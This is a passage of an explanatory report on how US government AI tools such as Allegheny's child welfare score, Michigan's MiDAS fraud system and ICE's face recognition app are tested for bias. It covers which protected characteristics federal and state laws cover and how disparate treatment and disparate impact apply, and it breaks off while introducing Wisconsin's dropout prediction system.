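# Testing government AI for discrimination: bias evaluation and protected characteristics in the United States

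## Government AI tools and how their outputs become decisions

Government bodies and publicly run services in the United States, such as police forces, courts, schools and hospitals, use AI to score, rank, match, identify and advise people. Federal and state laws forbid these institutions to discriminate by race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics, whether an official makes a decision alone or with the help of software. A bias evaluation tests whether a system's outputs, errors or effects differ between groups. The results are evidence of whether a tool treats people unequally, but a difference between groups is not necessarily a legal violation.

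The federal government reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact AI, the federal category for tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The count excludes states, counties and cities, which run some of the most closely studied tools.

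### Four kinds of tool

A risk score estimates how likely an event is, based on a person's records. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used one called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. It gives calls about suspected child neglect a score from 1 to 20. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as support for the workers who choose which calls to investigate.

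Ranking systems put applicants or cases in order, and matching systems search records for entries that disagree. Michigan's unemployment agency built a matching system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other government bodies and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. MiDAS used logic trees that people had programmed, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), so it was simpler than a model that learns from data.

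Face recognition compares a photograph with stored images and returns possible identities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that can capture a face, fingerprints or an identity document. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) submits the captured data to government matching systems, and the app displays possible matches with biographical details. The app went into operation on 20 May 2025, according to the *Mobile Fortify* entry in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses. Bloomberg reported in *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

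In 2026 Nevada's employment department was preparing to use a Google language model in appeals over unemployment benefits. A state employee acting as referee still holds the hearing. The model then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that in trials on old appeals the model sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents. The department's director said his staff had fixed these faults. The contract requires nine in ten of the model's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, but that figure alone does not show whose appeals make up the remaining tenth.

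The four kinds overlap. ICE also uses a language model to summarise tips from the public and recommend a category for each, so the model is a sorting tool too. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* entry classifies it as not high-impact.

### One call in Allegheny County

Suppose a teacher phones the county about a pupil who often arrives hungry and unwashed. A call screener checks the details, adds the other members of the household and looks up their names in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse links records on births, Medicaid, drug treatment, mental health, jail and probation, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. Differences between groups can enter the data before any calculation, because a family that relies on public clinics has more government records than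 one that pays for private care, even if both have the same troubles.

The model then turns the records into a prediction. Its developers started with nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014 and about 800 pieces of information available when each call came in. The model predicts whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. This outcome, called the target variable, stands in for serious harm, which the county cannot observe directly. If officials in the past removed children of one race more readily than others in similar circumstances, the model reproduces that disparity as a difference in predicted risk. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county had to abandon that target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

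A family's score also depends on how the software combines the predictions for several children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example from when the tool had two models. An older child scored 12 and 15, a younger one scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw 15, the highest of the four. Using the highest score tends to give larger families higher scores regardless of each child's condition, so groups with larger families tend to score higher.

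The threshold is the score above which a system flags a person. A score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 in the home, puts the call under a "high-risk protocol", and the software sets the default to investigate. A score of 1 to 12, with every child aged seven or older, sets the default to dismiss. Developers choose these cut-offs, and a different choice would flag a different mix of families. *The Devil is in the Details*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes this argument in its examination of the values built into the tool's design. Presenting the findings, the ACLU of Florida reported that households with disabled residents could receive higher-risk labels than other households, and that other designs could have had a less discriminatory impact with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

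Intake supervisors can override the software's default and regularly do. In one early study, they overrode it on about a quarter of the calls it had marked for mandatory investigation. Their decisions can narrow or widen racial disparities in the software's recommendations. In Allegheny, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that workers' decisions reduced the disparity. The tool alone would have recommended investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and under 21% of those involving white children.

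If the supervisor refers the teacher's call for investigation, the investigator never sees the score. The score has no direct influence after that point, but any later removal of a child follows from the investigation.

The county maintains that the tool has made screening fairer. Before 2016, its workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, where "risk" appears to mean the score the model would have given. The county also cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used referrals to which the tool did not apply as a comparison. They estimated that, among the highest-risk referrals, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This is compatible with the Carnegie Mellon result, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was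 introduced, while the Carnegie Mellon study isolated the tool's recommendations. A separate evaluation commissioned by the county also found smaller racial differences, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes them to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes", without separating their effects.

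### Error, difference and discrimination

In Allegheny, a false positive is a family that the tool flags although no judge would have removed the child within two years. A false negative is a child with a low score whom a judge later removes. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here the share of referred children whom judges remove. If two groups have different base rates, even a careful score will usually flag more people in one than in the other, so comparing flagging rates is not enough to tell whether the score is mistaken.

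From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS flagged claimants and issued fraud findings without human involvement, and it made mistakes on a very large scale. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, a ruling of the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, Judge Clay (2019) described the method as the claimants alleged it. One formula averaged a person's earnings over a quarter. A carpenter who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no further income, would appear to have earned $500 every week, and the software would treat the reported zeros as fraud. It then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked. Failure to respond within ten days counted as proof of intent. The penalty was four times the benefits at issue, on top of repayment.

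Estimates of the error rate vary with the cases that reviewers examined. The agency told FOX 17 (2015), a Michigan television station, that staff had rechecked 7,328 disputed cases and confirmed fraud in 582, about 8%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings examined in a later state review were wrong. Judge Clay called these errors "false-positives", but the 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong, whereas a false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system accuses. If an agency checks 100,000 honest claimants, wrongly accuses 930 of them and rightly accuses 70 other people, 93% of its accusations are wrong, but its false positive rate is under 1%.

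The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the fullest count of its mistaken fraud findings in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Human involvement probably helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so the software was usually wrong about intent. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes seized tax refunds, foreclosures and bankruptcies among roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement shared by about 3,000 of them.

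None of this establishes discrimination. The agency's published figures cannot show whether any group fared worse, because the agency divided them by whether an investigator had taken part, not by claimants' race, sex, age or disability. In its 2019 ruling, the court allowed the claimants to pursue a due process claim because they had plausibly alleged that the state took their property without adequate notice or a hearing. It rejected their equal protection claim because they had not alleged that officials intentionally singled them out. The parties later agreed to drop the equal protection claims against all the defendants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

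In Allegheny, by contrast, the gap between a third and 21% is a statistical difference between groups, and it would exist whether or not each recommendation was sound. It could reflect different circumstances, unequal records, past decisions by officials or a mixture of these. Such facts amount to unlawful discrimination only if a law covers both the characteristic and the programme, and the conduct meets that law's test. Some laws prohibit only intentional different treatment, while others also prohibit unjustified, disproportionate harm from a neutral rule.

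### Who runs evaluations, and with what access

Agencies are in the best position to test because they hold the case files and can learn what happened to the people in them, but they often do not control the model. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies disclosed the developer. ICE agents use the Mobile Fortify app, but another agency, CBP, operates the matching models, and the technology company NEC is CBP's vendor. ICE stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models and referred to CBP's entry for details. It listed pre-deployment testing as still in progress although its agents were already using the app.

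Vendors know how their models work and what data went into them, but they may never learn how individual cases ended. They also disclose little. In *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the think tank New America found performance metrics for only 16% of the department's contracted AI uses.

Auditors can examine individual decisions when law or a contract gives them access. According to the appeals court, Michigan's Auditor General conducted the review that produced the 93% figure, which covered more than 22,000 findings. Allegheny County hired outside evaluators. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, a consulting firm studied how staff used the tool and a Stanford researcher measured its effects. Such evaluators may see a great deal, but they are chosen and paid by the institution they study.

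Academics usually need an institution's cooperation to obtain case records or watch staff at work. This access can expose problems that don't appear in any dataset. For example, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny's call screeners and found that the screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Advocacy groups have less leverage, and when the ACLU asked the county and the tool's designers to comment on its audit, it received no response.

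Journalists work from public records, officials' answers and the accounts of people affected, and rarely see the model or its data. These sources were enough for FOX 17 to publish a damaging error count almost two years before Michigan finished its own. FedScoop noted that the news site 404 Media revealed the use of Mobile Fortify before the app appeared in the federal inventory.

### How testing became a government concern

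The Obama White House published a report on algorithms and civil rights in May 2016, and in 2020 the first Trump administration ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI. In 2022 the Biden White House issued the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on legally protected characteristics. It called for disparity testing before and after deployment and for independent evaluation, with results made public where possible. It cited the government's own risk tool for federal prisoners, whose general scales overpredicted reoffending for some groups of colour and whose violent crime scales underpredicted it for some. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added requirements for risk assessment, and a memorandum from the White House budget office followed in March 2024. In the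 Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), federal enforcement agencies declared on 4 April that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to any other practice. They traced possible discrimination to skewed data, to models that outsiders could not inspect, and to developers who misjudged where and how institutions would use their products. President Trump revoked the 2023 order after returning to office in January 2025, but his budget office kept the inventories of AI uses and the post of chief AI officer in each agency.

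## Protected characteristics in United States law

The United States has no single list of protected characteristics. Whether a trait is protected depends on the law, the activity and the organization involved. The federal statute on age discrimination in employment protects workers only from the age of 40, so a city can reject a job applicant for being 35 without breaking it. If the city's federally funded bus service turned away a passenger for being 35, a different statute that protects people of every age would apply. An agency planning a bias evaluation first has to work out which laws apply to it and to the activity, because those laws determine which groups it should compare.

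### Levels of scrutiny under the Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause binds every state and local body, and courts hold federal agencies to the same standard through the Fifth Amendment. The clause lists no characteristics, but courts demand a stronger or weaker justification depending on the trait the government uses to classify people. The Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026) describes three levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny applies to race, colour and national origin, and requires a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to sex and requires a classification substantially related to an important objective. Most other classifications, including income and disability, get rational basis review, under which courts uphold a rule that is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. Age also gets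 rational basis review, under which the Supreme Court in 1976 let Massachusetts require its state police officers to retire at 50.

Another case from that year, *Craig v. Boren*, applied intermediate scrutiny to a statistical prediction. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. It defended the rule with figures showing that police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, against 0.18% of women that age. The Court still struck the law down, because being male was a poor predictor of drunk driving. Courts would apply the same test to a risk score that used sex as an input, although the government could argue that a model combining sex with many other facts had a closer fit.

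A score that used race would face strict scrutiny under the Equal Protection Clause. If a model doesn't use race but its results still differ by race, a claimant under the clause must prove intent to discriminate. The equal protection claim over Michigan's MiDAS software failed because of this requirement.

### The main federal laws

Congress has also passed statutes that name protected characteristics. Several of them make nondiscrimination a condition of receiving federal money, such as a grant.

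| Law | Characteristics | Activity | Public bodies it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | None listed; level of scrutiny varies by trait | All government action | State and local bodies; federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment |
| Title VI, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, colour, national origin | Federally funded programmes | Agencies, schools, hospitals and police forces that receive the money |
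| Title VII, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Employment | Federal, state and local employers |
| Title IX, Education Amendments of 1972 | Sex | Federally funded education | Public school districts and almost all public colleges |
| Age Discrimination Act of 1975 | Age, at any age | Federally funded programmes, with employment mostly excluded | Bodies that receive the money |
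| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) | Age, from 40 | Employment | Federal, state and local employers |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Disability | Employment; state and local services | State and local bodies |
| Section 504, Rehabilitation Act of 1973 | Disability | Federally funded programmes; federal agencies' own programmes | Bodies that receive the money; federal executive agencies |
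| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) | Genetic information, including family medical history | Employment; health insurance | Federal, state and local employers |
| Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children | Housing and home loans | Housing authorities; cities that control land use |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer credit rights | Credit | Public lenders, such as state housing finance agencies |
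| Section 1557, Affordable Care Act | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | Health programmes | Public hospitals and state Medicaid agencies; the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS); public insurance exchanges |

Most of these laws prohibit discrimination based on a characteristic, such as race or sex, so they protect white people as well as Black people, and men as well as women. The Supreme Court confirmed this for Title VII in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), holding that a heterosexual woman who sued a state agency after it promoted a gay colleague did not need stronger evidence than a member of a minority would. However, the ADEA does not protect workers who are treated worse for being too young, and the ADA does not protect people who are treated worse for not having a disability.

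The funding statutes do not cover programmes that a federal agency runs itself. When ICE agents use the face recognition app Mobile Fortify, the Fifth Amendment and Section 504 apply to them, but Title VI does not.

Recent changes to this scheme have come largely from agencies and courts, which can change how a statute is applied but cannot remove a characteristic from its text. The Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) ended liability under the department's Title VI rules for neutral practices that cause unjustified harm. The Education Department (2026) did the same from 24 July, and HHS announced its own version on 23 July. Title VI still protects race, colour and national origin, but these three departments now enforce it only against intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title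 VI Regulations* (2026), written for nonprofit providers of services to older people, notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI and that the Fair Housing Act still recognises claims based on effects. Fourteen state attorneys general responded to the wider federal campaign in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress, and that state protections remain in force.

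### What states add

State laws often protect more characteristics than federal law does. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* lists 17 characteristics from state and federal law and instructs state agencies to evaluate all of them. The list includes marital status, military status, ancestry, creed and, in housing and lending, lawful source of income. However, the guidebook's worksheet for choosing which groups to test has rows for only four (race or ethnicity, age, sex or gender, and disability), so an agency that relied on the worksheet alone would leave most of the list untested.

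Michigan's Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act adds height and weight to the list of protected characteristics, but only in employment. If a city's hiring software gave heavier applicants lower scores, applicants in Michigan could challenge it on the basis of weight alone, while those in Virginia would have to connect their weight to a listed characteristic such as disability.

In California, section 11135 of the Government Code covers every programme the state runs or funds. Its list of protected characteristics includes medical condition and genetic information. Federal law protects genetic information only in employment and health insurance, so a Californian benefits office has a duty not to discriminate on that basis, which its counterparts in many other states lack. State lists generally do not bind federal agencies, even within the state.

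### Three public tools

A school district might score pupils on their risk of dropping out, using grades, absences, special education records and eligibility for free lunches. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, and Title IX covers sex. Section 504 and the ADA cover disability, which a special education record reveals almost directly. Free-lunch eligibility measures family income, which none of these laws protects. The statutes tied to federal funding also omit religion, so a pupil who faced religious discrimination would have to rely on the Constitution or on state law.

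A city's hiring screen is subject to a longer list of protected characteristics. According to a 2024 joint statement by the Justice Department and its partner agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator of job discrimination, enforces laws covering race, colour, sex, national origin, disability, religion, age from 40 and genetic information. Predictive accuracy does not generally excuse using race or sex directly. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against Los Angeles's water and power department, which had charged female employees higher pension contributions because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. Congress has been more permissive about age, and lets cities set maximum hiring ages for police officers and firefighters.

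A public hospital's triage model comes under the most specific of the three rules, which HHS wrote in 2024 to carry out Section 1557. Section 92.210 of the rule, published in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. A hospital therefore cannot avoid the rule by replacing its software with a printed checklist. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's analysis, points out that this includes flowcharts used for triage. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a summary by another law firm, adds calculators, screening tools and software inside medical devices.

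The rule imposes three duties:

- The hospital must not discriminate through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable and continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Section 92.210's duties to identify tools and address their risk of discrimination took effect in May 2025. The rule does not forbid a triage model from using age for good medical reasons, but the hospital has to know that age is in the model and address the risk. The section prescribes no test, metric or maximum disparity. As worded, the duty to identify tools covers only those with inputs that *measure* a protected characteristic. A model that used ZIP codes or past medical spending could carry similar information and fall outside that duty, though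 the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The HHS rule implementing Section 1557 excludes employers' employment practices, so a hospital's software for hiring nurses falls under the employment statutes even if its triage model falls under Section 1557. The rule also takes its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from HHS's Title VI regulations, so the July 2026 change to those regulations may narrow the rule too.

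### Sexual orientation and gender identity

Few federal civil rights statutes mention sexual orientation or gender identity, so most disputes depend on how courts interpret the word "sex". Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker for Clayton County, Georgia, lost his job after joining a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits firing someone for being gay. It reasoned that an employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, treats him worse because of his sex. The Court applied the same reasoning to an employee fired for being transgender. A city therefore cannot use a hiring screen that marks applicants down for being gay or transgender.

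The law is less certain for schools. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld West Virginia and Idaho laws that exclude transgender girls from girls' sports teams. It interpreted "sex" in Title IX as biological sex, "particularly in the sports context", and found *Bostock* irrelevant to sports. That definition could matter well beyond sports, but it does not by itself decide classroom cases. As the Congressional Research Service reports, Justice Gorsuch pointed out that *Bostock* had also assumed that sex meant biological sex, and the employees had still won. Before the sports ruling, several lower courts had applied *Bostock*'s reasoning to Title IX. It is therefore still an open question whether a dropout score that penalised transgender pupils would violate Title IX.

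The level of constitutional scrutiny that applies to transgender status is also unsettled. The Court did not decide it, and federal appeals courts disagree. The Court treated the sports laws as classifications by sex and found that they passed intermediate scrutiny. The majority said that a rule excluding every transgender student from a mixed team would raise the question. A score that used transgender status as an input would resemble that rule.

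In health care, the 2024 rule defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity. A federal court in Mississippi voided that part in October 2025, and HHS told hospitals in the Federal Register (2026) that it "cannot and will not" enforce it. The ruling left in place the rule's references to sexual orientation, pregnancy, intersex traits and sex stereotypes. The eCFR still listed gender identity in July 2026, so a hospital that checked only there could misjudge its federal duties.

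Some transgender people have turned to disability law. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia held that the ADA can protect people with gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel when their body does not match their gender identity. HHS has since taken the opposite view of Section 504 in a final rule, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026). NWLC opposes the rule and argues that HHS is misreading the statute. The dispute may matter less in states such as Virginia and Michigan, whose laws protect gender identity by name.

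### Language and dialect

No statute in the table lists language, so a person harmed because of limited English usually has to show a connection to national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court found that San Francisco's schools had violated Title VI by teaching about 1,800 Chinese-speaking students only in English, with no extra help. That decision relied on federal rules about the effects of a practice, which the Education Department and HHS have repealed. A separate statute, the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, still requires schools to take "appropriate action" against language barriers. Federal policy has otherwise moved away from language access. In March 2025, President Trump declared English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that had directed agencies to serve people with limited English.

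People with limited English have the clearest protection in health care. The Section 1557 rule defines national origin to include the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group, and it requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access. If a hospital uses machine translation for a text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, a qualified human translator must review the translation. A triage chatbot that worked well only in English would raise a problem under this rule even if it never recorded where patients came from.

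Dialect is harder to classify as a protected characteristic, because its speakers may have been born in the United States and speak only English. In 1979 a federal judge heard the case of Black children in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose teachers had not considered their home dialect when teaching them to read. He ordered the school district to help its teachers recognise the dialect and use that knowledge in reading lessons. He based the order on the 1974 education statute, not on a general right to equal treatment for dialects. Outside schools, a claimant would normally have to show that dialect was a proxy for race or national origin. The issue now also arises with software, because researchers have found that language models produce harsher judgments of speakers of African American English.

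### Poverty, criminal records and political opinion

Federal law protects only some of the characteristics revealed by the records in Allegheny County's data warehouse, which supplies data for its child welfare score. Medicaid enrolment mostly indicates low income, and jail and probation files indicate a criminal record. Neither is a protected characteristic in the federal statutes that govern child welfare. Mental health and drug treatment records may reveal a disability covered by the ADA, which protects people who have recovered from addiction or are in treatment and no longer use illegal drugs. A model could combine all four kinds of record into a single number, but a family would have a claim based directly on only some of them.

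Poor people have limited protection from discrimination in particular markets. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a public lender cannot reject borrowers because their income comes from public assistance. Virginia similarly prohibits discrimination based on lawful source of income in housing and lending. Neither provision would help a family whose Medicaid history raised its child welfare score.

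Congress has mainly regulated when employers may ask about criminal records. The Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act of 2019 stops most federal agencies from asking about criminal history before a conditional job offer. Wisconsin goes further by making arrest and conviction records protected characteristics in employment, although an employer may reject someone whose offence is substantially related to the job. Elsewhere, a rejected applicant may have to argue that a blanket exclusion causes unjustified harm to a racial group.

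The federal statutes in the table do not cover political opinion, but the First Amendment limits how public institutions can use it. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has barred governments from dismissing public employees over their party allegiance, except in posts where allegiance matters to the work. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act protects political affiliation and applies to the District's own agencies. Federal rules on ideological neutrality in language models concern the models' answers and do not make political opinion a protected characteristic.

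### Combinations of characteristics

An employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women well. For example, a hiring screen might consider 100 people from each of four groups and select 60 Black men, 60 white women, 40 Black women and 40 white men. The selection rate is 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women. Separate tests for race and sex would show no disparity, even though Black women are selected less often than Black men and white women.

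Courts at first resisted claims of combined race and sex discrimination. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women at the plant before 1964, so they had the least seniority and lost their jobs first. A federal judge in Missouri refused to treat Black women as a protected group of their own. He rejected the sex claim because the company had hired white women earlier, and he suggested that the plaintiffs join a separate lawsuit about race.

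Later courts disagreed. In 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer does not discriminate against Black men or white women. In 1994 another appeals court applied this reasoning to a public institution, the University of Hawaii, in a case brought by an Asian woman who had applied to run a law programme. The lower court had relied partly on evidence that the university had considered an Asian man and a white woman favourably. The appeals court found this insufficient, because an employer can be biased against Asian women while treating Asian men and white women fairly.

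These decisions interpret statutes that do not mention combinations of protected characteristics. The general ban in the Section 1557 rule does mention them, covering race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability "or any combination thereof". Section 92.210, on decision tools, omits those words, but the general ban also applies to a hospital that uses such a tool. A 2024 California act, SB 1137, added combinations to the state's employment, housing, education and business laws.

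The Virginia guidebook directs agencies to test combined groups and acknowledges that this requires larger datasets. It recommends at least 100 people in each group, but its own example has 45 women aged 18 to 34, 67 women aged 35 to 54 and 52 men aged 18 to 34. A small agency could easily owe a legal duty to a combined group that is too small to test reliably.

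## Disparate treatment and disparate impact

United States law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means an unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Disparate impact matters especially for AI because a model trained on past records can disadvantage a group that nobody meant to harm. Since April 2025, federal agencies have repealed many of their own rules against disparate impact, but private individuals and states can still enforce several laws that prohibit it.

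### One screening tool under both tests

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a county for jobs as emergency dispatchers, and the county uses software to choose whom to interview. The software scores each applicant's work history and deducts points for any gap in employment longer than six months. It selects 300 of the men (60%) and 200 of the women (40%), mainly because more of the women have taken time off to care for children.

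To prove disparate treatment, a rejected woman needs evidence that the county acted because of sex. Software that takes sex as an input would be such evidence, as would an email in which a manager proposed the deduction as a way to interview fewer women. Without evidence of this kind, her claim fails because a man with the same gap loses the same number of points.

A disparate impact claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, sets out three steps.

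The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. A low number of female dispatchers in the county doesn't prove this, since few women may have applied. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that compared a salmon cannery's mostly non-white cannery workers with its mostly white staff in other jobs, because the comparison did not identify the hiring practice responsible. In the dispatcher case, an expert could rerun the software without the deduction. If it then selected 51% of men and 49% of women, the deduction would account for nearly all of the gap. The effect of a single input is harder to isolate in a model that combines hundreds, but Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

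The county must then prove that the deduction is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII does not define either phrase. Employers have long relied on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines recognise three kinds of proof. The county could show that applicants' scores correlate with their later job performance. It could use a test made up of tasks from the job, such as handling a simulated emergency call. Or it could show that the software measures a trait the job requires, such as calmness under pressure. If dispatchers with gaps in their work history have performed as well as the others, the county will probably lose at this step.

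If the county succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the county refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose equally well with a smaller disparity. She might propose replacing the deduction with a ten-minute call-handling test that predicts mistakes just as well and selects men and women at similar rates. A bias evaluation of the software can supply evidence on the disparity and the alternative, but the county's justification requires a separate study of whether the score predicts good work.

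### Where effect is enough

The disparate impact claim comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for the better jobs at a power station in North Carolina. In that state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school by 1960. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs. It read Title VII as covering practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

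Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court reached the opposite result. The case concerned a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The rejected applicants had relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not cover government employers when they sued. The Court held that a racially unequal effect violates the Constitution only if the claimant can trace it to a discriminatory purpose.

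Congress extended Title VII to public employers in 1972, so a police applicant today can use either law. People wrongly accused of benefit fraud, like the MiDAS claimants, cannot use Title VII because it covers only employment.

*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) made intent harder to prove. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, scored well on several exams but repeatedly lost out to men with lower scores. Legislators must have known that the preference would favour men, but the Court upheld it. The Court held that a government acts with discriminatory purpose only if it chooses a policy at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", the harm to a group. Under this test, an agency does not show discriminatory intent merely by continuing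 to use a risk score after finding a racial disparity in it.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's practice of giving its driving test only in English. The text of Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, but the Justice Department's rules under it also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect. The Court assumed that those rules were valid but held that individuals could not sue to enforce them. Since then, anyone harmed by the unintended discriminatory effects of a federally funded programme has had to ask the agency that provided the money to act, which is not possible if the agency has repealed its rule on effects.

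### What intent means for a model

A court would look for intent in the people who designed, bought or used a model, since the model has none of its own. Intent is easiest to find when those people made a protected characteristic an input. Good motives do not generally make that choice neutral. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against a battery maker that had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though the company said it aimed to protect their future children.

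Intent is harder to find when a model learns a disparity from its data. The developers may not have known about the disparity, and under *Feeney* even knowledge is not enough to show intent. But the phrase "because of" can also have a purely causal meaning. If changing an applicant's recorded sex from male to female lowers the score, sex caused the lower score, whatever anyone intended. This reasoning works for a model that takes sex as an input, but it is harder to apply to one that receives only work histories, because there is no entry for sex to change. The leading cases are about decisions by people, and they leave open how courts should treat a pattern that a model learned without anyone choosing it.

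How officials respond to an evaluation may therefore be better evidence of intent than the disparity itself. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel applies *Feeney* to employers who refuse an alternative. It argues that an employer who rejects an alternative with no downside is more likely to have wanted the disparity. If the alternative costs more or works less well, the employer probably rejected it for those reasons. By this reasoning, an agency would take a greater legal risk by ignoring a fairer model of equal accuracy than by reporting a large disparity that it had no good way to reduce.

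### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is a hard case because it used race openly and its creators wanted to help the students it flagged. The state's Department of Public Instruction ran it from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, disciplinary records, family income, gender and race, to estimate whether a middle school student would graduate from high school on time. The department told PBS Wisconsin that the purpose of predicting the future from the past was "to change course in the present". Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's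 Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

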